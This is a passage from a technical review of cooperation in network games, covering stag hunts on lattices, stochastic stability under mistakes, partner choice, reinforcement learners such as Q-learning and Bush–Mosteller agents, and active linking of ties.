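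When half the agents cooperated at the start, the type of network made almost no difference in any of the four games. The only visible difference was in the snowdrift game, where the share of cooperators moved in slightly different steps as the payoffs varied. An agent with four neighbours changes its choice only when x_e passes a multiple of one quarter. The result held when Roca and colleagues ran the simulations up to ten times longer, lowered the update probability to 0.01, or let agents update one at a time.

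The network did matter in stag hunts that started with unequal shares of cooperators and defectors. A well-mixed population that starts with one third cooperators reaches full cooperation only if x_e is below 1/3. On lattices with four or six neighbours, cooperators won whenever x_e was below 1/2, just as they did from an equal start. This doubles the range of stag hunts that end in cooperation. From a start of two thirds cooperators, the lattice narrowed that range, because a well-mixed population would reach full cooperation for any x_e up to 2/3. Random and scale-free networks shifted the outcomes in the same direction but by less, and Roca and colleagues had no firm explanation for that.

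### A square of cooperators in a stag hunt

The corners of clusters explain why the lattice moves the threshold to one half. Consider a stag hunt with T = 0.5 on a lattice with four neighbours:

| Cooperating neighbours | Payoff from defecting | Payoff from cooperating, S = −0.6 | Payoff from cooperating, S = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.4 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
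| 3 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

With S = −0.6, an agent cooperates only if at least three of its neighbours do. In a square of cooperators surrounded by defectors, an agent on a side has three cooperating neighbours but an agent at a corner has only two, so the corners defect. The agents next to them then have only two cooperating neighbours left and defect as well, and defection spreads along the sides until no cooperators remain. Any other finite cluster also disappears, because the leftmost cooperator in its top row has no cooperator above it or to its left, and so has at most two cooperating neighbours.

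With S = −0.25, an agent cooperates if two of its neighbours do, so the cooperators at the square's corners keep cooperating. The square does not grow by itself, because a defector beside it touches only one cooperator. But a defector in a notch, or in a one-cell gap between two clusters, touches two and switches. Irregular clusters therefore fill out into rectangles, and rectangles that come close enough merge. In this way a lattice can reach full cooperation from a minority of cooperators. At S = −0.4 an agent on the lattice still needs only two cooperating neighbours, even though x_e is 0.44 and a well-mixed population with one third cooperators would end in full defection.

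The same square at S = −0.6 would grow under unconditional imitation. Its corner cooperators earn 0.8, and the defectors beside it earn 0.5, so the defectors copy the cooperators.

When agents have eight neighbours, clusters of cooperators can also stop growing. Roca and colleagues show this in a game with T = 0.2 and S = −0.6, where an agent needs at least four cooperating neighbours for cooperation to be its best response. A defector at a straight border has three and keeps defecting, but one beside a kink in the border has four and switches to cooperation. Some runs on a grid of 100 by 100 agents stopped with cooperators and defectors side by side because no kinks were left. This became very rare on larger grids, so it matters mainly for small populations.

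### Mistakes and the long run

In a stag hunt without mistakes, full cooperation and full defection are both stable. Economists call such states conventions, and they ask which convention a population would keep returning to if agents occasionally made mistakes. One common model is the logit response, in which an agent cooperates with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(π_C − π_D)))

Here π_C and π_D are the payoffs the agent would get from cooperating and defecting. The formula looks like the Fermi rule, except that the Fermi rule compares the agent's payoff with a neighbour's. At high β, mistakes are rare, and those that lose the most payoff are the rarest. In the donation game, defecting always raises the agent's payoff by kc, so with k = 4, c = 1 and β = 1 each agent cooperates 1.8 per cent of the time, whatever its neighbours do.

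For the stag hunt, suppose agents update one at a time, and define

V = (1 − T) × (ties between two cooperators) − S × (ties between two defectors)

When an agent switches, V changes by exactly the amount that the agent gains or loses. It follows that, in the long run, the population spends time in each state in proportion to exp(βV). On a network with E ties, the time spent in full cooperation divided by the time spent in full defection is

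exp(βE(1 − T + S))

This ratio does not depend on the shape of the network. For example, a five-by-five lattice whose edges wrap around has 50 ties. With T = 0.5 and β = 1, full cooperation on this lattice is about 270,000 times as common as full defection if S = −0.25. If S = −0.6, full defection is about 150 times as common as full cooperation.

Full cooperation is more common when S > T − 1, the same condition that decided what happened to the square. Under this condition, cooperating earns more on average than defecting against a neighbour who is equally likely to do either. Game theorists call such an action risk-dominant, and logit responders spend most of their time in the convention where everyone plays it. That convention doesn't always have the higher payoff. At S = −0.6, defecting against such a neighbour earns 0.25 on average and cooperating earns 0.2, so defection is risk-dominant,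 yet an agent with four neighbours would earn 4 under full cooperation and nothing under full defection.

A simpler model makes all mistakes equally likely. Watts and Jackson (2001), in *On the Formation of Interaction Networks in Social Coordination Games*, explain how Peyton Young, and separately Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, used it in 1993 to show that the safer convention also wins in well-mixed populations. The argument depends on how many mistakes it takes to get from one convention to the other. With 101 agents, T = 0.5 and S = −0.6, an agent cooperates if at least 55 of the 100 others do, so it takes 55 mistakes to leave full defection but only 46 to leave full cooperation. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends almost all its time in the convention that is harder to leave, here full defection. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time spent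 in it does not shrink to zero as mistakes become ever rarer.

For a large well-mixed population, that limit may be irrelevant in practice. If each agent errs 5 per cent of the time, the chance that 46 out of 101 err in the same round is about 1 in 10³². The change can be much faster on rings, which Glenn Ellison studied in 1993. At S = −0.6, an agent with one cooperating and one defecting neighbour defects, so a single agent that defects by mistake can convert its neighbours if they update before it does. Defection then spreads around the ring without further mistakes. At S = −0.25, cooperation spreads in the same way.

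Watts and Jackson also found a network on which the safer convention does not always win. In their example, four agents form a star and each gets 3 from a tie if both agents cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if they differ. Cooperation is safer and has the higher payoff. Yet one mistake by the hub can switch the population to either convention because the outer agents follow it, so both conventions are stochastically stable. Young had proved that only the risk-dominant convention is stochastically stable on any fixed network, but the proof assumes logit mistakes. Under that rule, the hub loses more by mistakenly defecting among cooperators than by mistakenly cooperating among defectors, so the first mistake becomes infinitely rarer than the second as β grows. Watts and Jackson consider this extreme, since mistakes that come from outside causes or poor calculation need not differ so much in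 frequency. The assumption about mistakes therefore determines whether a worse and riskier convention can last.

### Where imitation goes wrong

The stag hunt is a game of strategic complements, in which an agent has more reason to cooperate as more of its neighbours cooperate. In a game of strategic substitutes, such as the snowdrift game, an agent has less reason to cooperate as more of its neighbours do. Cimini, Castellano and Sánchez (2014) compared imitation with best response in one game of each type in *Dynamics to equilibrium in Network Games*. They used the replicator rule for imitation and ran both rules on random and scale-free networks. Half the agents cooperated at the start, and a tenth updated in each round.

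In their game of substitutes, neighbours can share a good, such as a drill. An agent gets 1 if it or at least one neighbour buys a drill, and a buyer pays c, which is less than 1. Buying counts as cooperating. A buyer always earns 1 − c, while a neighbour who borrows from it earns 1. Buyers therefore copy borrowers, never the reverse, so imitators end up with no drills. Everyone then earns 0, although any agent could earn 1 − c by buying one.

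Best responders avoid this outcome. An agent buys if none of its neighbours has a drill and stops if one of them does, so they settle into a state where each agent either has a drill or can borrow one. On a random network with average degree m, the share of buyers ρ is close to the solution of

ρ = exp(−mρ)

This gives 30 per cent for m = 4 and 17 per cent for m = 10. With m = 4 and c = 1/2, the average payoff is about 0.85, compared with 0.5 if everyone bought a drill. Agents with few neighbours buy most often, while hubs nearly always have someone to borrow from. More cooperation would lower the average payoff, so the share of cooperators is a poor measure of success in this game.

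Imitation produces more cooperation than best response in their game of complements. A cooperator loses a fixed amount c and gains α for each cooperating neighbour, while a defector gets 0. On random networks, both rules lead to full defection when α is low and to high cooperation when α is high. If half the agents cooperate at the start, the predicted change is near α = 2c/m, and the simulations approach this value as m grows. In the high-cooperation state, all imitators cooperate, even those with too few neighbours to recover c, whereas best responders with fewer than c/α neighbours always defect. On scale-free networks, cooperation rises gradually with α and starts at lower values of α as the network grows, because hubs have enough neighbours to gain from cooperating.

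Cimini (2017), in *Evolutionary network games*, found much the same pattern using equations that replace each agent's neighbours with average ones. One result changed sharply when agents could make mistakes: if imitators in the drill-buying game copied a lower-earning neighbour with a probability above c, everyone ended up buying a drill. That is also a poor outcome, since almost everyone could then save the cost by borrowing one.

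In these models, all agents have the same preferences. Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026), in *Network games with heterogeneous players*, let preferences differ, which can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises a neighbour's by b. Agent i also values each neighbour's payoff at α_i times its own, and prefers to act as its friends do. Without this preference for conformity, it would cooperate whenever α_i·b > 1. With b = 2 and a typical strength of conformity, agents with α_i above 5/8 always cooperate, those below 3/8 always defect, and those in between follow their friends, which makes the game a stag hunt for them.

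An agent with mostly hostile ties can instead become a "rebel" who does the opposite of its neighbours. If a conformist's only neighbour is a rebel, the network may never settle, because the rebel switches to differ from the conformist, who then switches to match. Cao and colleagues prove that large, sparse random networks almost surely contain such a pair if the types are scattered at random. They also simulated the game on friendship networks from 13 schools, using students' reported prosociality to set α_i. In the three networks that contained both conformists and rebels, the share of cooperators roughly equalled the combined share of conformists and agents who always cooperate. The students did not play the game, so the simulations show what such preferences would imply, not whether students choose best responses.

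### Best responders who choose their ties

A best responder may also want to choose whom it plays with. In a stag hunt, for example, two cooperators might get 5 each and two defectors 4 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 1. Mutual cooperation earns the most, but defection is safer. Against a neighbour who is equally likely to cooperate or defect, defection earns 3.5 on average and cooperation earns 3. Suppose each tie also reduces an agent's payoff, so that agents keep only the ties that earn them more than they lose.

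In *Network formation and social coordination* (Goyal and Vega-Redondo, 2005), an agent can create a tie without the other agent's consent. According to *Constrained Interactions and Social Coordination* (Staudigl and Weidenholzer, 2014), this leads to the safer convention when ties cost little and to the better-paying one when ties are costly. Staudigl and Weidenholzer analyse a version in which only the agent that makes a tie pays for it and counts the payoff from it, much as people follow others on social media. An agent can change its action and all its ties at once.

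This is because cooperators can avoid the cost of ties to defectors. Suppose half the population cooperates and a tie costs 1.5. A defector gains from ties to everyone and earns 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 per member of the population. A cooperator makes ties only to other cooperators, since a tie to a defector returns just 1. It earns (5 − 1.5)/2 = 1.75 per member of the population, so defecting is better. At a cost of 2.5, the defector earns 1 and the cooperator earns 1.25. They earn the same at a cost of 2, where the long-run convention changes.

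Watts and Jackson require both agents to agree to a tie, and each pays its cost. Agents reconsider one tie at a time, separately from their actions. With the same payoffs and a large population, the long-run conventions are:

| Cost of a tie | One agent can create ties, and changes ties and action together | Both agents must agree, and ties and actions change separately |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Defection | Defection |
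| 1 to 2 | Defection | Either |
| 2 to 4 | Cooperation | Either |

When the cost is below 1, even a cooperator and a defector both gain from keeping their tie. Everyone is therefore tied to everyone else, and defection, the safer convention, wins as it does in a well-mixed population. Above that cost, cooperators cut their ties to defectors. Two agents who start cooperating by mistake can then form a separate pair, which grows as others make the same mistake one by one. On a fixed complete network, about 60 per cent of the others would have to cooperate at the same time before another agent would choose to. But two agents who defect by mistake can break away from a population of cooperators just as easily, so choosing partners in this model removes the disadvantage of cooperation without giving it an advantage.

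Staudigl and Weidenholzer show that if nobody can support ties to more than half of the others, cooperation, the higher-payoff convention, wins at any cost up to 4. With 101 agents and ten ties each, ten agents cooperating by mistake are enough to start the shift to cooperation, because everyone else can then fill all their ties with cooperators. Leaving full cooperation takes at least 90 mistakes, because until then each agent can still find ten cooperators.

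This advantage depends on agents being able to move their ties quickly. In one of Staudigl and Weidenholzer's examples, each agent has two ties but can change only one when it changes its action. Two mistakes can then move the population from either convention to the other, and both conventions survive. In Watts and Jackson's model, a limit on ties changes the shape of the network but gives cooperation no similar advantage.

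### If agents foresee losing ties

Cooperation is harder in a prisoner's dilemma, because a myopic agent takes its ties as given when it chooses an action. It defects, and its partners leave only afterwards. An agent that looks further ahead has to weigh the gain from defecting now against the ties it would lose.

*Cooperation in Anonymous Dynamic Social Networks* (Lucier, Rogers and Immorlica, 2013) studies agents who make this calculation. Each agent survives a round with probability δ. It can support K ties that it proposes to random others, and it can also accept ties that others propose. Nobody can learn a stranger's past, so the only punishment for defecting is losing one's current partners.

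Suppose everyone else cooperates, δ = 0.9 and T = 1.5. A defector loses all its partners after each round, but it can replace the K ties it proposed at once. The real loss is in the ties that others propose. About 0.19K of these arrive each round, and a cooperator accumulates them while a defector has each for only one round. Averaged over a lifetime, a cooperator has 2K ties and earns 2K per round. A defector has 1.19K ties and earns 1.5 × 1.19K, or about 1.8K. Lifelong cooperation therefore pays better than lifelong defection. In general, this is true if

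T < 2/(2 − δ²)

The limit is 1.68 for δ = 0.9 and approaches 2 as lives become very long. Above this limit, an agent would defect even though it foresees losing every partner, because new partners are too easy to find.

This example only covers whether full cooperation can last. Lucier and colleagues show that, depending on the payoffs, patient agents may all cooperate, settle into a fixed mix of cooperators and defectors, or fail to sustain any cooperation. Defectors look for new partners every round, so they are more common among agents seeking ties than in the population as a whole. Under some payoffs, cooperation survives only if cooperators turn down some proposals at random. Cooperators miss out on some partners this way, but the refusals hurt defectors more because defectors depend on new ties.

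Agents with few ties are the most tempted to defect because they have little to lose. For some payoffs, a cooperator with hardly any partners has reason to defect, though such agents become rare when everyone can support many ties. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium however patient the agents are, because an agent that cooperates while everyone else defects lowers its own payoff and gains no lasting partners.

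## What happens when agents learn from their own rewards?

A myopic best responder always defects in a prisoner's dilemma because it calculates that defecting earns more. A reward learner learns only from the rewards its own actions have earned. If its neighbours respond to its behaviour, their responses affect its later rewards, so it may find that cooperating earns more. Whether it does depends on what it can observe, how much weight it gives to future rewards and how long it has to learn.

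### Satisfied and dissatisfied agents

One of the oldest learning rules is the Bush–Mosteller rule, which dates from 1955. Each agent has a probability p of cooperating and an aspiration level A, the payoff that would just satisfy it. In the version that Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, use, an agent that earns an average of r per neighbour receives the stimulus

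s = tanh(β(r − A))

The function tanh keeps s between −1 and 1, and β sets how sensitive the agent is to its payoff. The agent then changes p as follows:

| Last action | New p if satisfied (s ≥ 0) | New p if dissatisfied (s < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | p + (1 − p)s | p + ps |
| Defected | p − ps | p − (1 − p)s |

Satisfaction makes the last action more likely and dissatisfaction makes it less likely. For example, take an agent with two neighbours, p = 0.8, A = 1, β = 0.2 and c = 1:

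| Last action | Cooperating neighbours | New p if b = 6 | New p if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 2 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Cooperated | 1 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Defected | 2 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Defected | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Defected | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

When b = 6, one cooperating neighbour is enough to satisfy a cooperator, so two neighbouring cooperators tend to keep each other cooperating. When b = 2, even two cooperating neighbours only just meet an agent's aspiration, and cooperating never makes the agent more likely to cooperate again.

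In some simulations of this kind of learning, the network made no difference. The 1,000 agents had ten neighbours on average and played on lattices, random networks and scale-free networks, or in a population that got new random ties every round. With T = 1.5, S = −0.5 and an aspiration between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, 30 to 40 per cent of agents cooperated in every case. The network also made no difference under best response, but it did under most imitation rules. This suggested that a network helps cooperators only if agents compare their payoffs with their neighbours'.

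Ezaki and Masuda found an exception when they extended those simulations. They put 100 Bush–Mosteller learners on a ring and compared agents who stayed in place with agents whose positions changed at random after every round. With two neighbours and b/c = 6, agents cooperated more on the static ring. With b/c = 2, there was little difference, and the advantage of staying in place shrank as the number of neighbours grew. Assortment was about zero when positions changed, and it tended to be positive on static rings where staying in place raised cooperation. These static rings showed network reciprocity even though the agents did not compare payoffs with each other.

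The two results are compatible. Ezaki and Masuda found an effect only when b/c was large relative to the number of neighbours, whereas the payoffs T = 1.5 and S = −0.5 correspond to a donation game with b/c = 3, far below the average of ten neighbours. The table suggests why this matters. With A = 1 and c = 1, a single cooperating neighbour satisfies a cooperator with k neighbours only if b is greater than 2k, which is 4 for two neighbours and 20 for ten.

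But their result covers only a short period. Agents started with p = 0.8, and the main comparisons used the average over the first 25 rounds. On this measure, a static ring that only slowed the decline of cooperation would look much like one that sustained it.

### Learning what follows

The Bush–Mosteller rule has only one probability, so the agent cannot respond differently to helpful and unhelpful neighbours, except through their gradual effect on that probability. Q-learning lets it do so. The agent keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each of which estimates the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. The state is whatever the agent observes before it acts. After receiving a reward r and arriving in a new state s′, it changes one entry of the table:

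Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces the old estimate. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. In most of these models, the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the higher value.

Suppose an agent has four neighbours, two of whom cooperated in the last round, and T = 1.1 and S = −0.1. It cooperates, and this time three neighbours cooperate. Its average payoff is (3 × 1 − 0.1)/4 = 0.725. If its old estimate for cooperating in this state was 4 and the best value in the new state is 5, then with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 the new estimate is

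0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (0.725 + 0.9 × 5) = 4.1225

Defecting would have earned 0.825, only 0.1 more. Most of the update comes from the value of the next state, so expected future rewards can outweigh the immediate gain from defecting.

### What the agent observes

The choice of state limits what an agent can learn. Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, simulated a lattice where each agent's state was its own last action. Such an agent can learn only four rules: always cooperate, always defect, repeat the last action, or alternate. It cannot learn to cooperate more often when more neighbours cooperated in the last round, which is called conditional cooperation. They mainly studied agents who also get a reward for a good reputation. Without that reward, cooperation stayed low even when T was only 1.05 and S was 0. Fan, Song and colleagues, in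 *Incorporating social payoff into reinforcement learning promotes cooperation*, likewise note that Q-learning failed to produce cooperation in most studies of well-mixed populations and homogeneous networks.

If the state is the number of neighbours who cooperated in the last round, an agent with four neighbours has five states and 32 possible rules, such as cooperating whenever at least two neighbours cooperated. An agent with more states also needs more experience, since it learns about each state separately.

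A third option is for the state to include both the agent's own last action and its partner's. Two agents with this information can learn win-stay, lose-shift, a rule also known as Pavlov. A player repeats its action if its partner cooperated and switches if its partner defected. After a single defection, both players defect once and then return to cooperation. The defector therefore earns T and then P, where it could have earned R twice. Cooperation is better if R + γR > T + γP, which means

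γ > (T − R)/(R − P)

*Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) derives this threshold and confirms it in simulations of Q-learning. Above the threshold, the best reply to win-stay, lose-shift is the same rule. Below it, the best reply is to always defect. In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.5.

Learners may not find a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that they can move from constant defection to cooperation if their learning rate is small and their starting values are optimistic enough. At first, every action returns less than its estimated value, so the learners start switching to cooperation after mutual defection. Eventually they also learn to keep cooperating after both have cooperated.

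### Three or four neighbours

*Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how the number of neighbours affects Q-learners. The study simulated 2,500 agents on a lattice and varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 12. Each agent drew its neighbours at random from the nearest cells first and then from cells further away. Its state was the number of cooperating neighbours, and its reward was its average payoff per neighbour. The learning settings were α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. Each run lasted 2 million rounds, and the results are averages over the last 10,000 rounds of 50 runs.

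The payoffs were T = 1.1 and S = −0.1, as in the worked example. This is a donation game with b/c = 11, so the dilemma is mild. Under the conditions of Ohtsuki's rule, selection among imitators would favour cooperation when each agent has up to ten neighbours.

Among the Q-learners, cooperation peaked at about three neighbours and then declined. Even at that peak, an agent cooperated for only about 6 rounds at a time and defected for about 15, which implies that it cooperated in roughly three rounds out of ten. With one neighbour, agents defected almost all the time and cooperated only when exploring. With 12, they typically cooperated for a single round before defecting again.

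Ku and colleagues explain the peak as a balance between having enough information and being able to use it. An agent with one neighbour can tell only whether that neighbour cooperated. An agent with 12 neighbours has 13 states and 26 values to learn, and it hardly ever sees the states in which most neighbours cooperate. It therefore never forms a stable policy and keeps switching. Agents were generally more inclined to cooperate when a larger share of their neighbours did, which means that many had learned a form of conditional cooperation. Agents with three neighbours were the most inclined to cooperate in almost every state.

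The left side of the peak may also have a simpler cause. If each agent picks its neighbours independently, it may pick one that doesn't pick it in return. The chance that a given neighbour also picked the agent is only one in four when each agent has one neighbour, compared with three in four when each has three. Agents can hardly learn to reciprocate if the neighbours they observe are not observing them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because cooperation also peaked on scale-free networks, among agents with four neighbours.

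The choice of state also limits cooperation. In Ku and colleagues' model, all agents act at the same time, and an agent's next state depends only on what its neighbours have just done, so its own action cannot affect that state. Neighbours respond one round later, when the agent is already updating a different choice. A single act of cooperation therefore gets no credit for the help it brings. An agent can still learn to associate cooperating with being helped if it cooperates for several rounds and its neighbours start to reciprocate. A long spell of defection can likewise lower the value of defecting as neighbours withdraw their help. This would fit the pattern of short spells of cooperation between longer spells of defection.

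### Hubs that defect

On scale-free networks, hubs almost always defected, while agents with few neighbours cooperated much more. This is the reverse of the usual result under imitation, where hubs are often the most reliable cooperators.

Cooperating hubs do well under imitation because their neighbours copy them, but Q-learners do not copy anyone. Averaging payoffs matters less for Q-learners than for imitators, because dividing all of an agent's rewards by its number of neighbours rescales its Q-values but should hardly change which action has the higher value.

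Too much information may not fully explain why the hubs defect. On the lattice, agents with many neighbours switched often, as one would expect if they had failed to settle on a policy. The hubs defected for very long stretches, which looks more like a settled choice. With 100 neighbours, individual changes mostly cancel out, so the share who cooperate changes little from round to round, and a hub could easily learn that defecting earns 0.1 more. An agent with four neighbours has noisier rewards and may be slower to notice the difference.

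### Whether learners need their neighbours' payoffs

Ku and colleagues' agents see what their neighbours do but not what those neighbours earn, yet cooperation depends strongly on how many neighbours each agent has. This contradicts the broad claim that network structure matters only when agents compare payoffs. The simulations behind that claim used agents with a single probability of cooperating, who could not base their choices on their neighbours' last actions.

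But Ku and colleagues' results do not establish network reciprocity. Showing it would require comparing the same Q-learners on fixed and reshuffled networks, as Ezaki and Masuda did for Bush–Mosteller learners. Ku and colleagues report that cooperation neither needed nor produced obvious spatial patterns. Their simplified theory, which ignores agents' positions, also reproduced the rise and fall of cooperation. However, the theory uses agents' preferences from the simulations, so it already includes any effect of the network on those preferences. It was also less accurate for two to four neighbours, where cooperation was highest and neighbours' actions were correlated, so some local clustering may matter there.

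The narrower idea that payoff information helps cooperation has better support. *Local and global stimuli in reinforcement learning* compares agents who respond only to their own results with agents who respond to the results of their whole neighbourhood. Those who respond to the neighbourhood are decisive in sustaining cooperation, which the others fail to sustain. In *Interaction state Q-learning promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, agents observe their neighbours' actions, and also sharing information about the neighbours' payoffs raises cooperation. Given Ezaki and Masuda's exception, these results don't show that payoff information is essential.

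Where agents learn also affects cooperation. Zheng and colleagues report that Wang, Shi and Zhou (2025) found that reinforcement learners on a lattice benefit from local interaction only if they play and learn within overlapping neighbourhoods. *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods* (2007) finds that imitators on a square lattice can cooperate more when the two neighbourhoods differ. It fixes the neighbours that agents play with and varies the set they can copy. An imitator can benefit from seeing a successful strategy further away, but a reward learner has to learn how the agents it plays with respond.

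Repeated play with the same neighbours also seems to affect whether agents learn to cooperate. In *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (2023), agents can act on intuition or give up some payoff to deliberate about whether a game is one-shot or repeated. When most games are one-shot, agents acting on intuition cooperate with a probability of around 0.1, however many neighbours they have. Agents with two neighbours develop a cooperative intuition only once more than half of games are repeated, while those with many neighbours do so at a lower share. More neighbours help here, perhaps because each one provides more practice, but in Ku and colleagues' model each additional neighbour also adds a state to learn about.

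### Memory, foresight and time

Across these models, cooperation usually does best when α is small and γ is large. An agent with a small α keeps more of its past experience. After ten updates of an entry, the old estimate has 35 per cent of its weight at α = 0.1, but 0.1 per cent at α = 0.5. A large γ makes it worthwhile to give up a gain now for better treatment later. A reward ten rounds ahead counts for 35 per cent of its value at γ = 0.9 and 3 per cent at γ = 0.7.

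Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, found that two learners with strong memory and foresight act much like win-stay, lose-shift players and maintain a high level of cooperation. With weaker memory and less foresight, they first become tolerant of each other's defections, and then both end up defecting. The researchers also found that short-sighted learners can still cooperate at a moderate level if they retain enough of their past experience.

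*Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024) studies 10,000 agents on a lattice who choose whether to pay into shared pots. Cooperation appears only when agents update their estimates slowly (a small learning rate α) and give future rewards heavy weight (a large discount factor γ). Zheng and colleagues also report that Q-learners in this game cooperate at a lower multiplier on contributions than agents who imitate by the Fermi rule, so reward learning does not always produce less cooperation than imitation.

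In Ku and colleagues' model, cooperation was negligible for any number of neighbours when γ was 0.7 or lower. For the same payoffs, the win-stay, lose-shift threshold for two players is only 0.1. The agents on the lattice therefore need far more foresight than two players with a simple cooperative rule, although the two cases also differ in what the agents observe. A larger α lowered the peak in cooperation for small neighbourhoods but raised cooperation for large ones, where agents see many states so rarely that a small α makes learning about them too slow.

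The effect of exploration is less consistent. Without it, a learner might never retry an action that once turned out badly, but random moves also disrupt cooperation. Ding and colleagues found that more exploration could help or harm, depending on the patterns of cooperation the two learners had settled into. According to *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, the conditions under which individual learners cooperate are contested. In its simulations of two learners, a low exploration rate helped cooperation, and random fluctuations in the learning process itself doubled the final rate of cooperation to as much as 80 per cent.

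Settings that favour cooperation can also make learning very slow. If an agent keeps getting the same reward, the error in its estimate shrinks by a factor of 1 − α(1 − γ) with each update. The estimate therefore takes on the order of 1/(α(1 − γ)) updates to settle, which is 100 for α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 but 10,000 for α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. Du and colleagues ran their simulations for 100,000 steps and found that even a reward for reputation did not sustain cooperation when α was close to 0 or γ was close to 1. They argue that when γ is very high, distant expectations obscure the benefit of reputation, but slow learning may also contribute.

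Agents take even longer to learn about rare states. Suppose an agent with 12 neighbours is in some state once in 10,000 rounds and prefers to defect there. With ε = 0.01, it tries cooperating in that state about once in 200 visits, or once in 2 million rounds. In a run as long as Ku and colleagues', it would get about one chance to learn what cooperating there leads to. The decline in cooperation beyond three or four neighbours may therefore depend partly on the length of the run, and might be smaller if agents grouped similar states instead of learning about each one separately.

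## How does cutting and forming ties help cooperators among imitators?

On a fixed network, cooperation survives among imitators only if copying happens to leave cooperators next to one another. Agents who can change their ties can also make defectors earn less than cooperators by leaving them with fewer partners. With b = 3 and c = 1, a defector gets 3 from each cooperating partner and a cooperator gets 2. If nearly everyone cooperates, a defector with less than two thirds as many partners as a cooperator therefore earns less in total, and imitators will tend to copy the cooperator.

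### When ties change much faster than behaviour

Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, worked out this effect in a model they call active linking. Two agents without a tie form one at rate α_iα_j, where α_i is agent i's propensity to make ties. A tie breaks at rate γ_ij, which depends on whether it joins two cooperators, two defectors or one of each. If N_ij pairs of some kind could have a tie and X_ij of them do, then

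dX_ij/dt = α_iα_j(N_ij − X_ij) − γ_ijX_ij

The first term counts new ties and the second counts broken ones. They balance when the fraction of pairs with a tie is

φ_ij = α_iα_j/(α_iα_j + γ_ij)

If ties change much faster than behaviour, they reach this balance before anyone revises their action. Each pair then has a tie for a fraction φ_ij of the time, so its average payoffs are the usual ones multiplied by φ_ij. The population therefore behaves like a well-mixed one playing a game with these rescaled payoffs.

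Suppose that a pair without a tie takes a month to form one on average, that a tie between two cooperators lasts four months, and that a mixed tie lasts 13 days. Two cooperators then have a tie 80 per cent of the time, and a cooperator and a defector have one 30 per cent of the time. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs become:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3 |
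| **Defect** | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | 0 |

Cooperating now earns more against a cooperator, and defecting still earns more against a defector, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 1.6x − 0.3(1 − x) and a defector earns 0.9x. These payoffs are equal at x = 0.3, so cooperation spreads once more than 30 per cent cooperate and dies out below that. At the tipping point in a population of about 100, a cooperator has 24 cooperating and 21 defecting partners and earns 48 − 21 = 27. A defector also earns 27, with only nine cooperating partners.

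Pacheco and colleagues express the general condition in terms of

r = (φ_CC − φ_CD)/φ_CC

The game becomes a stag hunt if r > c/b, and the tipping point is then at x = (1 − r)c/[r(b − c)]. In the example, r is 0.625 and c/b is one third, so the condition holds. The lifetime of ties between defectors doesn't matter, because two defectors give each other nothing. A lone cooperator among defectors still does badly, so active linking explains how cooperation can spread from a sizeable minority but not how that minority arises.

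Making ties easier to form can remove the advantage. Suppose ties between cooperators last five times as long as mixed ties, and two cooperators are tied half the time. A mixed pair is then tied a sixth of the time, and r is 0.67. If all ties form 20 times as fast but last as long as before, two cooperators are tied 95 per cent of the time and a mixed pair 80 per cent, so r falls to 0.16. Cooperation can then no longer resist defection at b/c = 3, because defectors replace lost partners almost at once.

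The theory assumes that ties change far faster than behaviour, but Pacheco and colleagues found that its fast-tie formula remained accurate in simulations with only one round of tie changes for every ten rounds of strategy updates. The simulations had 100 agents, half of them cooperators at the start. With one round of tie changes for every hundred rounds of strategy updates, the population behaved as if its ties were fixed. *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, a 2026 paper, studies the same fast-tie limit for agents who can cooperate to any degree between 0 and 1.

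Active linking puts no limit on the number of ties. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2010), in *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks*, instead kept the total constant. When a tie breaks, one of its two ends, picked at random, gets a tie to a random stranger. Let q_CC, q_CD and q_DD be the probabilities that the three kinds of tie break when they come up for review. If behaviour stays the same for long enough, the numbers of ties settle in the proportions

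x²/q_CC : 2x(1 − x)/q_CD : (1 − x)²/q_DD

These are the proportions for random mixing, each divided by how easily that kind of tie breaks. A rare defector among cooperators therefore has q_CC/q_CD times as many ties as they do. It earns T per tie where a cooperator earns 1, so full cooperation can resist defectors if

q_CD/q_CC > T

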